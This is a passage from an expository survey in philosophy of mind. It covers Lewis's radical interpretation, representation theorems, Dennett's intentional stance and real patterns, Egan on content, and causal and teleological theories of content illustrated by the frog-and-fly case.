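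The interpreter can break the tie by looking at what Karl has seen. Suppose he has lived in the same town for years, and it has rained there on about six in ten mornings that looked like this one. Someone who learns from experience roughly as we do would have a credence in rain of about 0.6. Charity favours the interpretation with 0.6 and 5, because on the other one Karl's credence is only half what his experience supports. If it had rained on only three such mornings in ten, charity would favour the other interpretation of the same choice, on which he hates getting wet.

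The interpreter would still need charity if she watched Karl for longer. On a brighter morning his credence in rain might be half as high, but then the product of credence and dislike is 1.5 on both interpretations, and he leaves the umbrella at home. As long as one interpretation always gives him half the credence and twice the dislike of getting wet, such mornings cannot separate them. Pouring rain can separate them, but only if the interpreter assumes that Karl believes what he sees. He should then be almost certain of the rain, so the product is about 10 on one interpretation and 5 on the other. If the only umbrella in the house is a beach umbrella, which bothers him to degree 7 to carry, he will take it if he minds getting wet to degree 10 but not if he minds to degree 5. Without the assumption, his credence could be 0.5 even in a downpour, and the two interpretations would agree here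 as well.

Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, uses cases where evidence and behaviour interact in this way to argue that Lewis's interpreter cannot score an interpretation separately for how well it fits Karl's evidence and how well it fits his actions, and then balance the two scores. The interpreter also has to consider what Karl would do if he had different evidence. Karl may be afraid of clowns even if he never sees one, because he would run away if he did.

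### What representation theorems leave open

Decision theorists have proved that a person's preferences can sometimes settle what the umbrella example leaves open. Their representation theorems began with Ramsey's work on bets. Roughly, if a person's preferences satisfy certain conditions, there is exactly one way to assign probabilities to events and values to outcomes so that the person always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. (The zero and the unit of value are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.) If Karl's preferences satisfied the conditions, credences of 0.3 and 0.6 could not both fit them, so it might seem that the interpreter doesn't need charity.

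However, the conditions require much more than rationality. Jeffrey's theorem, for instance, applies only to someone with preferences among uncountably many propositions. Elliott points out that even an ideally rational person can have preferences that fit several combinations of probabilities and values.

The uniqueness is also limited to one kind of interpretation, as Lyle Zynda argued in 2000. Suppose we measure Karl's belief on a scale from 1 to 10, by multiplying his probability by 9 and adding 1. His credence of 0.6 in rain becomes 6.4, and his credence of 0.4 in dry weather becomes 4.6. These numbers are not probabilities, since they add up to 11 although complete certainty is only 10. But we can predict all the same choices from them if we also change the rule, so that Karl takes his umbrella whenever

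(strength of belief in rain − 1) ÷ 9 × badness of getting wet > 2

The same method also works with the square of the probability, which is more than a change of units like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit. On the squared scale, Karl is two and a quarter times as confident of rain as of dry weather, rather than one and a half times. His preferences alone do not show which scale measures his confidence. The theorem gives a single answer because it assumes that he has probabilities and maximises expected utility.

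Karl may behave just as if he had certain probabilities, but nothing in the representation theorems implies that these are his degrees of belief, as Easwaran (2014) observes in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*. Meacham and Weisberg conclude in *Rejecting Representationalism* that these theorems can neither show what degrees of belief are nor justify the rule that we should maximise expected utility.

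Even finding out Karl's preferences is hard. In one of Elliott's examples, Karl is cycling along a two-lane path when he sees another cyclist coming towards him in his lane. He would most like to change lanes. His second choice is to keep going and let the other cyclist go round him, and his last is to stop. To check this, an observer might ask what Karl would do if he could not change lanes. But Karl would have to find out that he couldn't, and he might then suppose that the other cyclist couldn't either, in which case he would stop. His choice would then depend on what he had just learned, so it would not show what he preferred before.

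Hattiangadi and Stefansson argue that interpretivists who rely on representation theorems have three options, all incompatible with radical interpretation. Their argument is a good reason not to try to read Karl's mind from his choices alone, but Elliott replies that Lewis never tried to. Lewis needed charity because he expected behaviour to fit several interpretations.

Lewis accepted that some indeterminacy would remain even with all six constraints. Different grammars can assign the same truth conditions to Karl's sentences, and if no interpretation fits perfectly, several may be equally good compromises, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he refused to believe that two interpretations with different beliefs, desires or truth conditions could both fit perfectly. He called this a credo. If anyone proved otherwise, he wrote, it would only show that we had not yet found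 all the constraints, so no example could count against his view.

### The rational pattern as a job description

Lewis later thought that his 1974 paper had conceded too much to Davidson, and in a letter that Elliott quotes, he called it "too behaviouristic". If believing something were just a matter of being best interpreted as believing it, given one's evidence and behaviour, then a belief would not be a state inside Karl that makes him act. Lewis was sure that beliefs are such states. He was therefore a functionalist, who thought that a state's typical causes and effects make it the belief or desire it is. Roughly, the belief that it is raining is the state that usually arises when people see or hear rain, and that leads those who want to stay dry to take umbrellas. In humans, some pattern of connections between neurons presumably has these causes and effects, and if so, that pattern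 is the belief.

On this account, to describe Karl as rational is to describe how his inner states cause one another and cause his behaviour. The rational pattern specifies causal roles, and physical states fill them. Davidson's interpreter does not need facts about the inside of Kurt's head, but Lewis's interpreter needs such facts about Karl to find out which of his states fill the roles. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) adapts Lewis's problem to AI systems, replacing the physical facts with computational ones.

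Lewis also thought that we assign content to a mental state to keep track of what the state does, just as we assign numbers to temperatures to keep track of which things are hotter. This reverses the usual order of explanation, in which Karl's belief makes him take an umbrella because it has the content that it is raining. More than one assignment would usually fit the causal roles, so Lewis added limits on what anyone could intelligibly believe or want. These rule out, for example, a basic craving for a saucer of mud.

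Lewis is closer to the causal theorists than the label "interpretivist" suggests. He agreed that a state typically caused by round things is a good candidate for the experience of seeing something round. But if the state never led people to believe that something round was in front of them, or to act accordingly, it would be a poor candidate. Fodor holds that a mental symbol gets its content from its own link to a property, whereas Lewis makes the content of each state depend on the whole network of causes and effects.

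Most of this network is inside Karl. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) illustrates this with Pierre, who has heard that a city called "Londres" is pretty. We can truly say that Pierre believes London is pretty, but only because the city he has heard about happens to be London. If the city had been Bristol and everything in his head had been the same, he would have believed that Bristol was pretty. Lewis wanted his interpreter to assign Pierre the same beliefs in both situations, because these are the beliefs that guide what he does. Davidson saw no need for a second kind of content that ignores a thought's history.

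### Is this a reduction?

Lewis intended it as one, and his method for carrying it out was to write down everything folk psychology implies about beliefs, desires and the other mental states, then replace each mental word with "some state". The result describes only how these states relate to one another, to what reaches the senses and to bodily movements. The beliefs and desires are whichever states come closest to fitting the whole description, provided they come close enough.

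Davidson's argument against strict laws does not block this method, because Lewis's definitions describe what typically happens and so allow exceptions. According to folk psychology, people have only "a modicum of rationality". As Elliott stresses, Lewis did not look for the interpretation that makes Karl as rational as possible, since everyone knows that people make mistakes. This modest standard helps with Cherniak's objection about finite creatures, although Lewis did not say exactly how much rationality is enough.

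Lewis's theory is a reduction only if someone can describe near-enough rationality without normative words. His principle of charity contains an "ought". He later held that folk psychology distinguishes descriptively between more and less rational people, and then predicts that most of us will be rational enough. But he never wrote out the standards, and said that he was offering "not analyses, but a recipe for analyses". If McDowell is right that no set of rules can capture rationality, nobody could follow the recipe. Chalmers similarly argues that Williams's naturalistic account of content seems to require a naturalistic account of rationality first.

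### A person whose states play the wrong roles

Lewis identified a belief with the state that typically plays a certain role, so he had to decide what to say about someone in whom that state plays a different role. He answered with the example of a pocket calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. In this model, a certain hardware state counts as having the number 6099241494 stored in register 17 because of what the state normally does. Suppose the state does something else in one defective calculator. Lewis held that this calculator still has the number in register 17 whenever it is in that state, because the state's normal role in the model determines what it stores.

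Lewis thought the same applies to people. Karl may believe that he is a fool and want to be famous, even if nothing he does or has experienced suggests it, because he is in the states that typically play the roles of that belief and that desire in other human beings. Lewis could therefore disagree with Davidson about Kurt and the washing line. If the neurologist finds the brain state that generally plays the role of a belief in rain in human beings, Lewis could say that Kurt believes it is raining and that the state is misfiring in him.

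On this view, what Karl believes depends partly on other people, which seems odd because his beliefs seem to be entirely his own affair. Lewis admitted this and offered a compromise. Karl's beliefs are states inside him, but they count as those beliefs partly because of what such states do in others of his kind. This limits how much other people matter, since the states could not have typical roles if most people were exceptions. But Karl belongs to many kinds, broad and narrow, and if two of them support different interpretations, there may be no fact about which one is right.

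An example from Pautz makes the compromise harder to accept. He aims it at Williams, who also assigns contents to inner states, but it applies to Lewis as well. Sally has no language. Throughout her life, a certain brain state has occurred when she saw lions and has made her run away. One day a pebble triggers this state, and it makes her reach for the pebble. She has no experience of a lion and no tendency to do anything that would make sense if one were there. A theory that assigns content by the state's usual role implies that she nevertheless briefly and secretly believes a lion is present. Pautz finds this incredible, though he allows that someone might be in pain while the pain played none of its normal roles. The difference may be that pain has a feel that could remain without its usual causes and effects, whereas it is hard to say what would remain of Sally's belief.

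## The chess computer and Dennett's intentional stance

Pautz's example of Sally and the pebble is awkward for Lewis because he, unlike Dennett, identified beliefs with states inside the believer. On Dennett's view, what Sally believes depends on which interpretation of her as a rational agent best predicts what she does. Someone who thought she believed a lion was present would expect her to run away. She reaches for the pebble instead, so on this view she has no such belief, whatever state her brain is in.

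### Predicting a chess move

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) explained his approach with a chess-playing computer. Suppose Ana is playing against it and wants to know how it will reply if she attacks its bishop. She could take what he called the physical stance and predict the reply from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. She would have to trace the effects of her keystrokes through every circuit until the machine printed its move, which would work in principle but take far too long. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, such as when they predict that a computer will not answer because it is unplugged.

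From the design stance, Ana would ignore the physical details and assume that the machine will work as its makers intended. If she had the program, she could work out the machine's reply by following its instructions with pencil and paper. We take the design stance when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for their designers to predict in this way.

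Ana's best hope is the intentional stance, in which she treats the machine as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, broke the method into steps:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will do what best serves those desires if those beliefs are true.

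The machine ought to believe that the pieces are where they actually are, and it ought to want to give checkmate, win pieces and protect its own. If only one move saves the bishop without losing something more valuable, Ana expects the machine to make that move.

Like Lewis's principle of charity, the method relies on what an agent ought to believe and want. Dennett credits the agent with every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. False beliefs need a special explanation, which will involve mostly true beliefs. For example, a man who wrongly believes there is a snake on the next barstool is right that he is in a bar, that there is a barstool beside him and that he seems to see a snake. For desires, Dennett begins with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, then adds whatever the agent thinks will help it get them.

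Ana's prediction can fail even if the machine is working perfectly. She may be wrong about what information it has, such as a record of her weaknesses, or she may be a worse player than it is. The program may also have flaws. Dennett's advice is to start by assuming perfect rationality and then revise downwards. If the machine keeps grabbing pawns it should leave alone, Ana can allow for that. But each exception gives her less reason to expect its beliefs, desires and moves to fit together, and after enough exceptions she will be predicting from the design stance instead. This suggests a practical answer to how rational a creature must be to have beliefs. It must be rational enough for the intentional stance to be worth using.

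A successful prediction of this kind does not explain how a system manages to be rational. Dennett was willing to bet that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. Anyone can predict this without knowing about brains, and the prediction would hold equally for Martians who could talk to us. He compared using words like "belief" and "message" in psychology to taking out a loan of intelligence, which theorists must eventually repay by describing mechanisms whose parts need no intelligence.

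### The lectern and the thermostat

In 1971 Dennett claimed only that we can explain and predict the chess computer's moves by ascribing beliefs to it, and he dismissed doubts about whether it really had them. Ten years later he made the stronger claim that believing something is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts, and whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief.

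This seems to count too many things as having beliefs. We could interpret the lectern in Dennett's lecture room as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there, which would explain why it doesn't move. Dennett excluded the lectern because this interpretation doesn't help us predict anything new. We already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and invented attitudes to match.

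A thermostat is a limiting case of a system with beliefs. We can correctly predict that it will turn off the boiler when it comes to believe that the room is warm enough. But anyone who understands the mechanism can predict this from its design, so the intentional stance saves very little effort. The thermostat's states also have very little content. The same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to different equipment, so at most it believes that something or other is too high or too low.

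Dennett then imagined improving the thermostat. An engineer gives it a camera that recognises shivering people, and enough knowledge of geography to conclude that if it is in Winnipeg in December, it is probably somewhere cold. It chooses its own fuel and buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each of its states now has many more causes and effects, and it becomes much harder to find another job the device could do without internal changes. Eventually only one interpretation is practically possible, although he thought others always remain possible in principle. Its beliefs are about this particular boiler because that is the one it controls, so he too let causal links help to fix content. He did not think that real belief begins at any particular point in this process.

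### What the Martians would miss

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to Dennett that perhaps we take the intentional stance only because we are not clever enough to do without it. He imagined Martians who understand us the way engineers understand thermostats. They can follow every particle on Wall Street and calculate the closing prices days ahead, without thinking of anyone as buying or selling. If we are believers only for observers who need the intentional stance, then we are not believers for the Martians, and whether someone has beliefs depends on who is observing.

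Dennett replied that the Martians would miss something objective. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict every movement of his fingers as he dials and every vibration of his vocal cords. He could have used different words, or a colleague could have placed the order, and the effect on the market would have been much the same. If the Martians fail to see this, they have missed a real pattern.

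Dennett also imagined a contest between a Martian and a human being. They hear Mrs Gardner on the phone to someone who will be home within the hour with the boss for dinner, and she asks for a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will stop outside within an hour and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating the car's whole route, including the braking that prevents a collision five miles away. To him the human's success looks like magic. Dennett admitted a flaw in this story, since a Martian who competes with a human being already treats her as having beliefs and wanting to win. He thought the Martians must at least have the concept of a believer, because beings who observe, predict and communicate have to take the intentional stance towards themselves.

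A weaker form of Nozick's objection still holds. The Martians could also calculate what would have happened if the broker had used other words, and so learn, one by one, all the facts about the market they seemed to be missing. They would lack only a way of grouping these facts. Dennett therefore needed to explain how a grouping can be objective.

### Stripes in the noise

Dennett (1991) explained this in *Real Patterns* with a computer-printed image of ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so the image shows five black bars. He printed several versions, with random noise changing different numbers of dots, and asked what it means to say that the bars are really there.

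Sending the image dot by dot takes 900 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A sender could instead describe the stripes and record which dots do not fit. For Dennett, a pattern is real if it permits a description of the data that is shorter than listing every bit, even if nobody has thought of that description. His test draws on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness.

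How much the stripes save depends on the noise. Suppose each dot has the same chance *p* of being wrong, independently of the others. Information theory gives the smallest average number of bits per dot that can record the errors:

*p* × log₂(1/*p*) + (1 − *p*) × log₂(1/(1 − *p*))

With 10 per cent noise, this comes to about 0.47 bits per dot, or 422 bits for the whole image. The table compares the results for four levels of noise with the number of bits needed to list the position of every wrong dot. Each position takes 10 bits, because nine bits can distinguish only 512 dots.

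| Noise | Wrong dots, on average | Bits to list their positions | Fewest bits that can record them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 9 | 90 | 73 |
| 10 per cent | 90 | 900 | 422 |
| 25 per cent | 225 | 2,250 | 730 |
| 50 per cent | 450 | 4,500 | 900 |

At 10 per cent noise, listing the exceptions one by one already saves nothing. A more efficient code saves bits by using very few for the dots that fit. Even at 25 per cent noise, this code and a description of the stripes together take fewer than 900 bits, so the stripes are real by this test. At 50 per cent, no saving is possible. Dennett included an image like this, made by the same program as the others, and thought there was something self-contradictory about saying that it contained an indiscernible pattern.

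A short name, such as "F", can't replace a description of an image unless the receiver already knows which image it stands for. A system that names every possible image of 900 dots needs names as long as 900 bits.

Dennett moved from stripes to beliefs by using the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented and which takes place on a grid of cells that are either on or off. A cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on at the next step, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell will be off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict each step perfectly. A large enough arrangement of cells, perhaps ten trillion of them, could work as a computer and play chess against itself. An observer who knew this could predict White's move by working out the best one in her head, instead of updating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. She would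 sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly or stray cells might damage the machine. Her predictions would still exploit a real pattern, even though the rule for single cells already determines every step.

Fodor thought that beliefs are real only if the pattern in people's behaviour comes from a matching pattern of sentence-like structures in their brains. Dennett answered with a second set of images, made by a program that scattered black dots thickly around certain columns and thinly elsewhere, then repeatedly picked three dots in a column and gave all three the majority colour. Fairly sharp stripes emerged, although no step of the program drew a stripe. In 1981 he had expected some version of Fodor's hypothesis about the brain to prove correct, but he denied that the reality of beliefs depended on it.

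### What depends on the observer

The shorter description exists even when people don't notice the stripes. Whether they notice them depends on their eyes and on the form in which they receive the data. If someone turns the image into a string of symbols, each standing for four dots, the stripes become very hard to spot, because ten is not a multiple of four.

The choice between patterns is less objective. Dennett imagined two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the colour of the next dot. Jones relies on the stripes and allows for frequent errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but does more work before each bet. When Brown calls the simpler pattern a mere appearance, Jones points to his winnings: "If it were an illusion, I'd be broke." Which pattern is better to use depends on how much mistakes cost and how much time the gambler has.

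A test that many patterns can pass may not be enough to establish what exists. *Is any pattern nonreal?* (McAllister, 2026) compares Dennett's idea with a proposal by the philosophers Bogen and Woodward, who thought that data contain many patterns but the world contains relatively few phenomena. McAllister had objected in 1997 that they did not coherently explain how to tell which patterns are evidence of a phenomenon. Dennett can count any pattern that shortens the description as real, but then he has to accept that real patterns can conflict.

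Dennett did accept this. Suppose Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires, but they sometimes make different predictions. Out of a hundred predictions, both get 80 right and both get 6 wrong. Brown alone is right on 7, and Jones alone is right on the other 7. Each scores 87, and neither can find anything in his failures that would help him improve. They may disagree even about whether Ella will kill herself. If Brown predicts that she will and she does, he was right that time, but Jones was right on other occasions when Brown was wrong, and each attributes his own failures to noise.

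Dennett concluded that there may be no further fact about which interpretation gives Ella's real beliefs. He thought Davidson's comparison with units of measurement was too mild, since changing units does not change any forecast. He granted that a closer look at the details might have shown what Ella was about to do, but said that this would mean leaving the intentional stance for the design or physical stance. Lewis or Fodor could answer that those details are the right place to look, because if beliefs are states of Ella's brain, one interpretation may match those states better even though both predict equally well. Dennett's conclusion follows only if predictive success is all that counts. He also thought that ties between interpretations hardly matter in practice with human beings.

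Critics have often accused Dennett of instrumentalism, the view that talk of beliefs is useful for prediction but does not describe anything real. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* notes that criticism of his idea that we are free to take the intentional stance or not was often intemperate. Dennett replied that the choice is free, but whether the stance would succeed is an objective fact. By contrast, nobody gets rich by betting on the patterns astrologers see in human affairs. He compared beliefs to centres of gravity, and was amused when one critic objected that centres of gravity are useful fictions and another, Dretske, objected that they are real. Dennett declined to call his view realism or instrumentalism because he thought the view was clearer than either label.

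This still leaves open who the interpreter is. If she is an actual person, the account looks circular. Ana's beliefs would depend on her neighbour's view of her, but that view consists of beliefs, which would depend on someone else's view of the neighbour. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* discusses this objection from Williams and adds that an actual interpreter may have the wrong interests, since a correct interpretation of a lion has to reflect what matters to the lion. An actual interpreter's senses are also too limited, because we should be able to credit bees with beliefs about ultraviolet colours that we cannot see.

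The solution in *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* is an ideal interpreter who knows everything relevant and has only the interests that any agent must have. The paper borrows John Hawthorne's idea that every agent is interested in truth, because anyone who wants to know whether it is raining wants to know whether it is true that it is raining. An interpreter who is concerned with truth is not working from physics alone, so the paper accepts some circularity and gives up the hope of a reduction. Lewis wanted a reduction and treated the interpreter as dispensable.

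Dennett could also do without actual interpreters, because his claim is about how well the intentional stance would work if anyone used it. But he cannot so easily replace them with an ideal interpreter, because one with unlimited knowledge and time would have no reason to prefer a quick, fallible prediction to a slow, perfect one. Predicting Ella from her beliefs rather than her particles is an advantage only to interpreters with limits, even though the existence of a pattern, measured in bits, does not depend on those limits.

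### Egan on content as a gloss

The philosopher of cognitive science Frances Egan gives our explanatory purposes a role in theories of the brain as well. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, she rejects the view that the states cognitive science describes have their contents essentially and get them from some privileged natural relation. One of her examples is Shadmehr and Wise's theory of reaching, in which the brain works out the positions of the hand and the target, subtracts the hand's position from the target's, and converts the result into changes in joint angles. If the hand is 10 centimetres to the right of a fixed point and 20 beyond it, and a cup is 30 to the right and 50 beyond, the hand has to move 20 to the right and 30 forward. A sailor who knows the distance and bearing of both his ship and a buried treasure from his home port can work out his course by the same subtraction.

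Egan holds that the mathematical description specifies what kind of mechanism this is. The mechanism would still subtract if it steered a ship. The ordinary content, that one state represents the position of a cup, is a gloss on the mathematics. We use the gloss to explain how the subtraction helps people pick up cups. Chomsky goes further and denies that the internal states in such theories represent anything. Egan thinks Chomsky is partly right to treat talk of representation as informal presentation, but that his version leaves too little of it to describe the abilities the theories are meant to explain.

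Egan's view resembles Dennett's in making everyday content depend on what we want to explain. But her gloss applies to states inside a person, while his patterns are in the behaviour of whole agents. She also keeps mathematical content. A mechanism subtracts if we can pair its physical states with numbers so that the causal relations among the states match subtraction. The difficulty is that such mappings are easy to find, as Egan remarks.

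### A coin detector goes to Panama

Many philosophers would say that the chess computer has only derived intentionality, while Ella's thoughts are about things in their own right. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) argued against this distinction using a much simpler machine. A device in an American drinks machine detects quarters, the 25-cent coins. When a coin passes its tests, the device enters a state he called Q, and the machine accepts the coin. Q means that a quarter has arrived. If a worthless metal disc produces Q, the device has made a mistake.

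Someone now ships the device to Panama, where standard vending machines cannot tell the quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from American quarters. The local Pepsi-Cola franchise owner installs it because it accepts these coins. Nothing inside the device has changed, but the same state now means that a quarter-balboa has arrived, so the device makes a mistake when an American quarter produces that state. Dennett thought that if the device had reached Panama by accident, its first acceptance of a quarter-balboa would have meant nothing, and the state would have acquired its new meaning only when someone put the device to use.

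Fodor thought such machines irrelevant to the mind because their content is derived. Dennett responded with a story about a man who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and goes into hibernation until 2401. He builds a robot to carry his capsule and keep it safe. Since he will be asleep, the robot must find its own energy, recognise dangers, learn from its mistakes and form alliances with other robots. It may even take up projects that defeat his purposes. Dennett argued that if the robot's content is derived because the man built it to protect him, then ours is derived too, since we are, in the biologist Richard Dawkins's description, survival machines for our genes. We can ignore that purpose and choose our own, but the robot can do the same, so Dennett concluded that human content is no less derived than the machine's.

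The obvious objection is that natural selection has no intentions, whereas the franchise owner wanted a device that would accept quarter-balboas. Dennett agreed that selection has no foresight and represents nothing, and that genes have no intelligence at all. But he held that selection can still favour a feature for one reason rather than another. For example, we have hearts because they pump blood, not because they make a rhythmic sound. He also used selection to explain why the intentional stance works on animals, since a species whose members rarely did what suited their needs would not have lasted.

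Dennett traces human content to a process that has no thoughts rather than to a user or designer, so his answer does not show that this content is derived in the usual sense. A causal theorist who treats selection as a source of content can agree with him about that process and call the result original intentionality, because no thinker gave it to us. The Panama example matters instead for what follows if a state gets its meaning from its history of selection and use. A thinker then cannot discover that meaning just by looking inward, and the history may fit more than one meaning equally well. Dennett accepted both consequences, and thought that where two interpretations of our purposes have equal support, no deeper fact decides between them.

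## The frog, the fly and causal theories of content

A frog shoots out its tongue at small, dark things that move past it. Most of them are flies, but the frog also snaps at a lead pellet if someone flicks one past. In both cases, the same state of the frog's visual system triggers the tongue. That state might represent a fly, or food, or just something small, dark and moving. Dennett's coin detector raised a similar question, but the owner of the drinks machine had installed it for a purpose. Nobody installed the frog's visual system, so if its states have content, that content is original.

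Philosophers use the frog to test causal theories of content. On the simplest such theory, a state represents whatever causes it. The frog would then be right about the pellet, just as Ana would have been right about the oat drink, and no frog could be wrong.

### Information without error

Dretske began with information, which he thought had existed long before there were minds. Tracks in the snow carry information about animals whether or not anyone looks at them. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gave this definition:

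A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is F if and only if the probability that *s* is F is 1 given *r* and *k*, but less than 1 given *k* alone.

Here *k* is whatever the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if its reading leaves no chance that the tank is empty. The connection must also hold as a matter of law. Ana's thermometer carries no information about her neighbour's room, even if both rooms are at 22 degrees, because it would still read 22 if that room were colder.

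Dretske defended requiring a probability of 1 by considering what would follow if 0.9 were enough. A signal might make it 0.91 probable that a ball is red and 0.91 probable that it is large, but only 0.83 probable that it is both. The signal would then carry the information that the ball is red and the information that it is large, but not the information that it is both. Information could also be lost along a chain of signals even though every link passed it on. No lower threshold seems to fit what we say about knowledge, either. If someone draws a ball blindly from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, she does not know that it is red, so it would be odd to say she has that information. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thought Dretske was mistaken to require a probability of 1, but not that the mistake was fatal to the project.

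Information in this sense cannot be false. Suppose flies cause the frog's state 95 times out of 100 and pellets cause it the other 5 times. Given the state, the probability of a fly is only 0.95, so the state does not carry the information that there is a fly, even when there is one. It does carry the information that there is a fly or a pellet, which is true every time. In a pond without pellets, the state may carry the information that there is a fly, but in that pond the state never occurs without a fly. Dretske accepted this, and said that false information is not a kind of information, just as a decoy duck is not a kind of duck.

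Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the logician's term for a statement with "or". If both flies and pellets cause a state, a causal theorist needs a reason to say it means *fly* and is sometimes false, rather than *fly or pellet* and always true. The problem also arises when no one has made an error. When a friend's story about his dog reminds Ana of her childhood cat, the story causes her to think of a cat, but she has not mistaken the story for one.

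Dretske's first answer was that a state acquires its content during learning. Suppose a teacher trains Ana's son to recognise dogs by showing him only real dogs in good light, until a certain state in his brain responds to them. After the lessons end, a fox at dusk produces the same state. Dretske could say that the state has failed to do what it was trained to do, so the boy falsely believes there is a dog. Fodor objected that a fox would have produced the same state during the lessons, so it is just as accurate to say that the boy learned to respond to dogs or foxes. Appealing to the teacher's intention to teach him about dogs would only explain the boy's thoughts in terms of the teacher's.

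In 1986 Dretske proposed instead that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. To indicate something is to carry information about it in the strict sense, but a state can have this function without performing it, just as a stopped clock still has the function of showing the time. This made his theory a version of teleosemantics, the family of causal theories in which a state's content comes from what it was selected to do. The selection may be natural selection over generations or a process within one lifetime, such as learning.

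Dretske's own example was an ocean bacterium that contains tiny magnets. The magnets pull the bacteria towards magnetic north, which in their habitat leads them down to sediment with little oxygen, where they can live. Someone with a bar magnet can lure them upwards to their death. If the magnets' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, they have indicated it wrongly. But they indicate low oxygen only by indicating the direction of the magnetic field, and they indicated that correctly. The frog raises the same problem, since a fly affects its brain only through the light that reaches its eyes. A theory of content has to explain why the frog's brain state is about the fly rather than the light.

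Dretske replied that a creature with determinate contents must be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing. No fixed list of signs would then cover every way it could detect a fly, so its state would be about the fly rather than about one of the signs. Barry Loewer pointed out that learning stops at death, so the list is fixed after all. Dretske's reply also seems to deny determinate content to innate perception, and he later appears to have dropped learning as a general requirement.

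An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a further difficulty with his definition of indicating. Selection can favour a state for indicating flies only if the state did indicate flies. His definition requires the probability of a fly, given the state, to be 1, so the state must never have occurred without a fly during the period of selection. It is hard to believe that the ancestors of today's frogs never snapped at anything else.

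### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor did not think that biology could solve the disjunction problem. Suppose that flies were the only small, dark, moving things around a pond. Snapping at flies was then as useful to frogs as snapping at small, dark, moving things, so we can describe the function of the frog's detector either way. If the detector's content depends on which description we choose, it is not a fact about the frog.

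His own solution relied on the idea that errors are parasitic on correct uses. Suppose that a symbol in Ana's mind occurs when she sees a dog, and sometimes when she sees a fox at dusk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Fodor's theory implies that the symbol means *dog* if it satisfies three conditions:

1. It is a law that dogs cause the symbol.
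2. Anything else that causes the symbol does so only because dogs do, and the reverse is not true.
3. This dependence holds at a single time, and is not just a matter of which link came first.

To check the second condition, we imagine breaking one link at a time. If dogs no longer caused the symbol, foxes wouldn't cause it either, because they cause it only when Ana mistakes them for dogs. But if she learned to tell foxes from dogs at dusk, dogs would still cause it, so the dependence is asymmetric. The third condition excludes cases like Pavlov's dogs, which came to salivate at a bell because food had made them salivate earlier. The link with the bell depended historically on the link with food, but salivating does not mean *food*.

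The frog's case differs from Ana's. Flies and pellets affect the frog in the same way, since both are small, dark and moving. If we altered its visual system so that flies no longer triggered the state, pellets would stop triggering it too, and vice versa. The dependence is symmetric, so the frog's state cannot mean *fly*. The best remaining candidate is *something small, dark and moving*, because flies and pellets trigger the state only by having these features. On this reading, a frog that swallows a pellet gets no food but is not mistaken about anything.

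Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected that a microelectrode in the right place could produce Ana's dog symbol whether or not dogs did. The electrode's effect would not depend on the effect of dogs, so the symbol would fail the second condition, as would nearly every other symbol in her brain. Several critics also asked why the links should depend on one another in the way Fodor needs, with foxes triggering the symbol only because dogs do. The obvious explanation is that the symbol means *dog* and Ana mistakes the fox for a dog, but a theory meant to explain meaning can't rely on that. Fodor sometimes argued as if it were enough to consider imaginary thinkers who satisfy his conditions. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* argues instead that we have to find out whether the laws that govern actual thinkers show the dependence.

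### What the tongue needs and what the eye responds to

Millikan and Karen Neander both use natural selection to determine the content of the frog's state, but they look at different parts of the frog. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* compares their theories in detail.

Millikan thinks of every representation as a message between a producer and a consumer that selection has adapted to each other. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps its tail on the water, and other beavers dive. The first beaver produces the signal, and those that dive consume it. In the frog, the producer is the visual system and the consumer is the mechanism that controls the tongue. To find the content of the frog's state, Millikan first identifies the consumer's function, which is to feed the frog. She then looks at past occasions when snapping fed the frog and asks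 what the state had to correspond to for that to happen. The answer is food at that place and time. So the state means that there is frog food here now, and it is false when a pellet triggers it.

This theory doesn't require that the state was ever a reliable sign of food. The ancestors of frogs might have survived even if only one snap in five caught something edible. The theory also explains why the state is not about light or patterns on the retina, since neither provides nutrition.

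However, an infected fly would not have helped the frog either, and neither would a healthy fly with a crow nearby. Neander argued that on Millikan's theory the state should therefore mean something like *uninfected food with no crow about*. Millikan replied that the visual system would also need the function of producing states that correspond to such specific conditions. It could have that function only if it responded to signs of infection and crows, and it does not.

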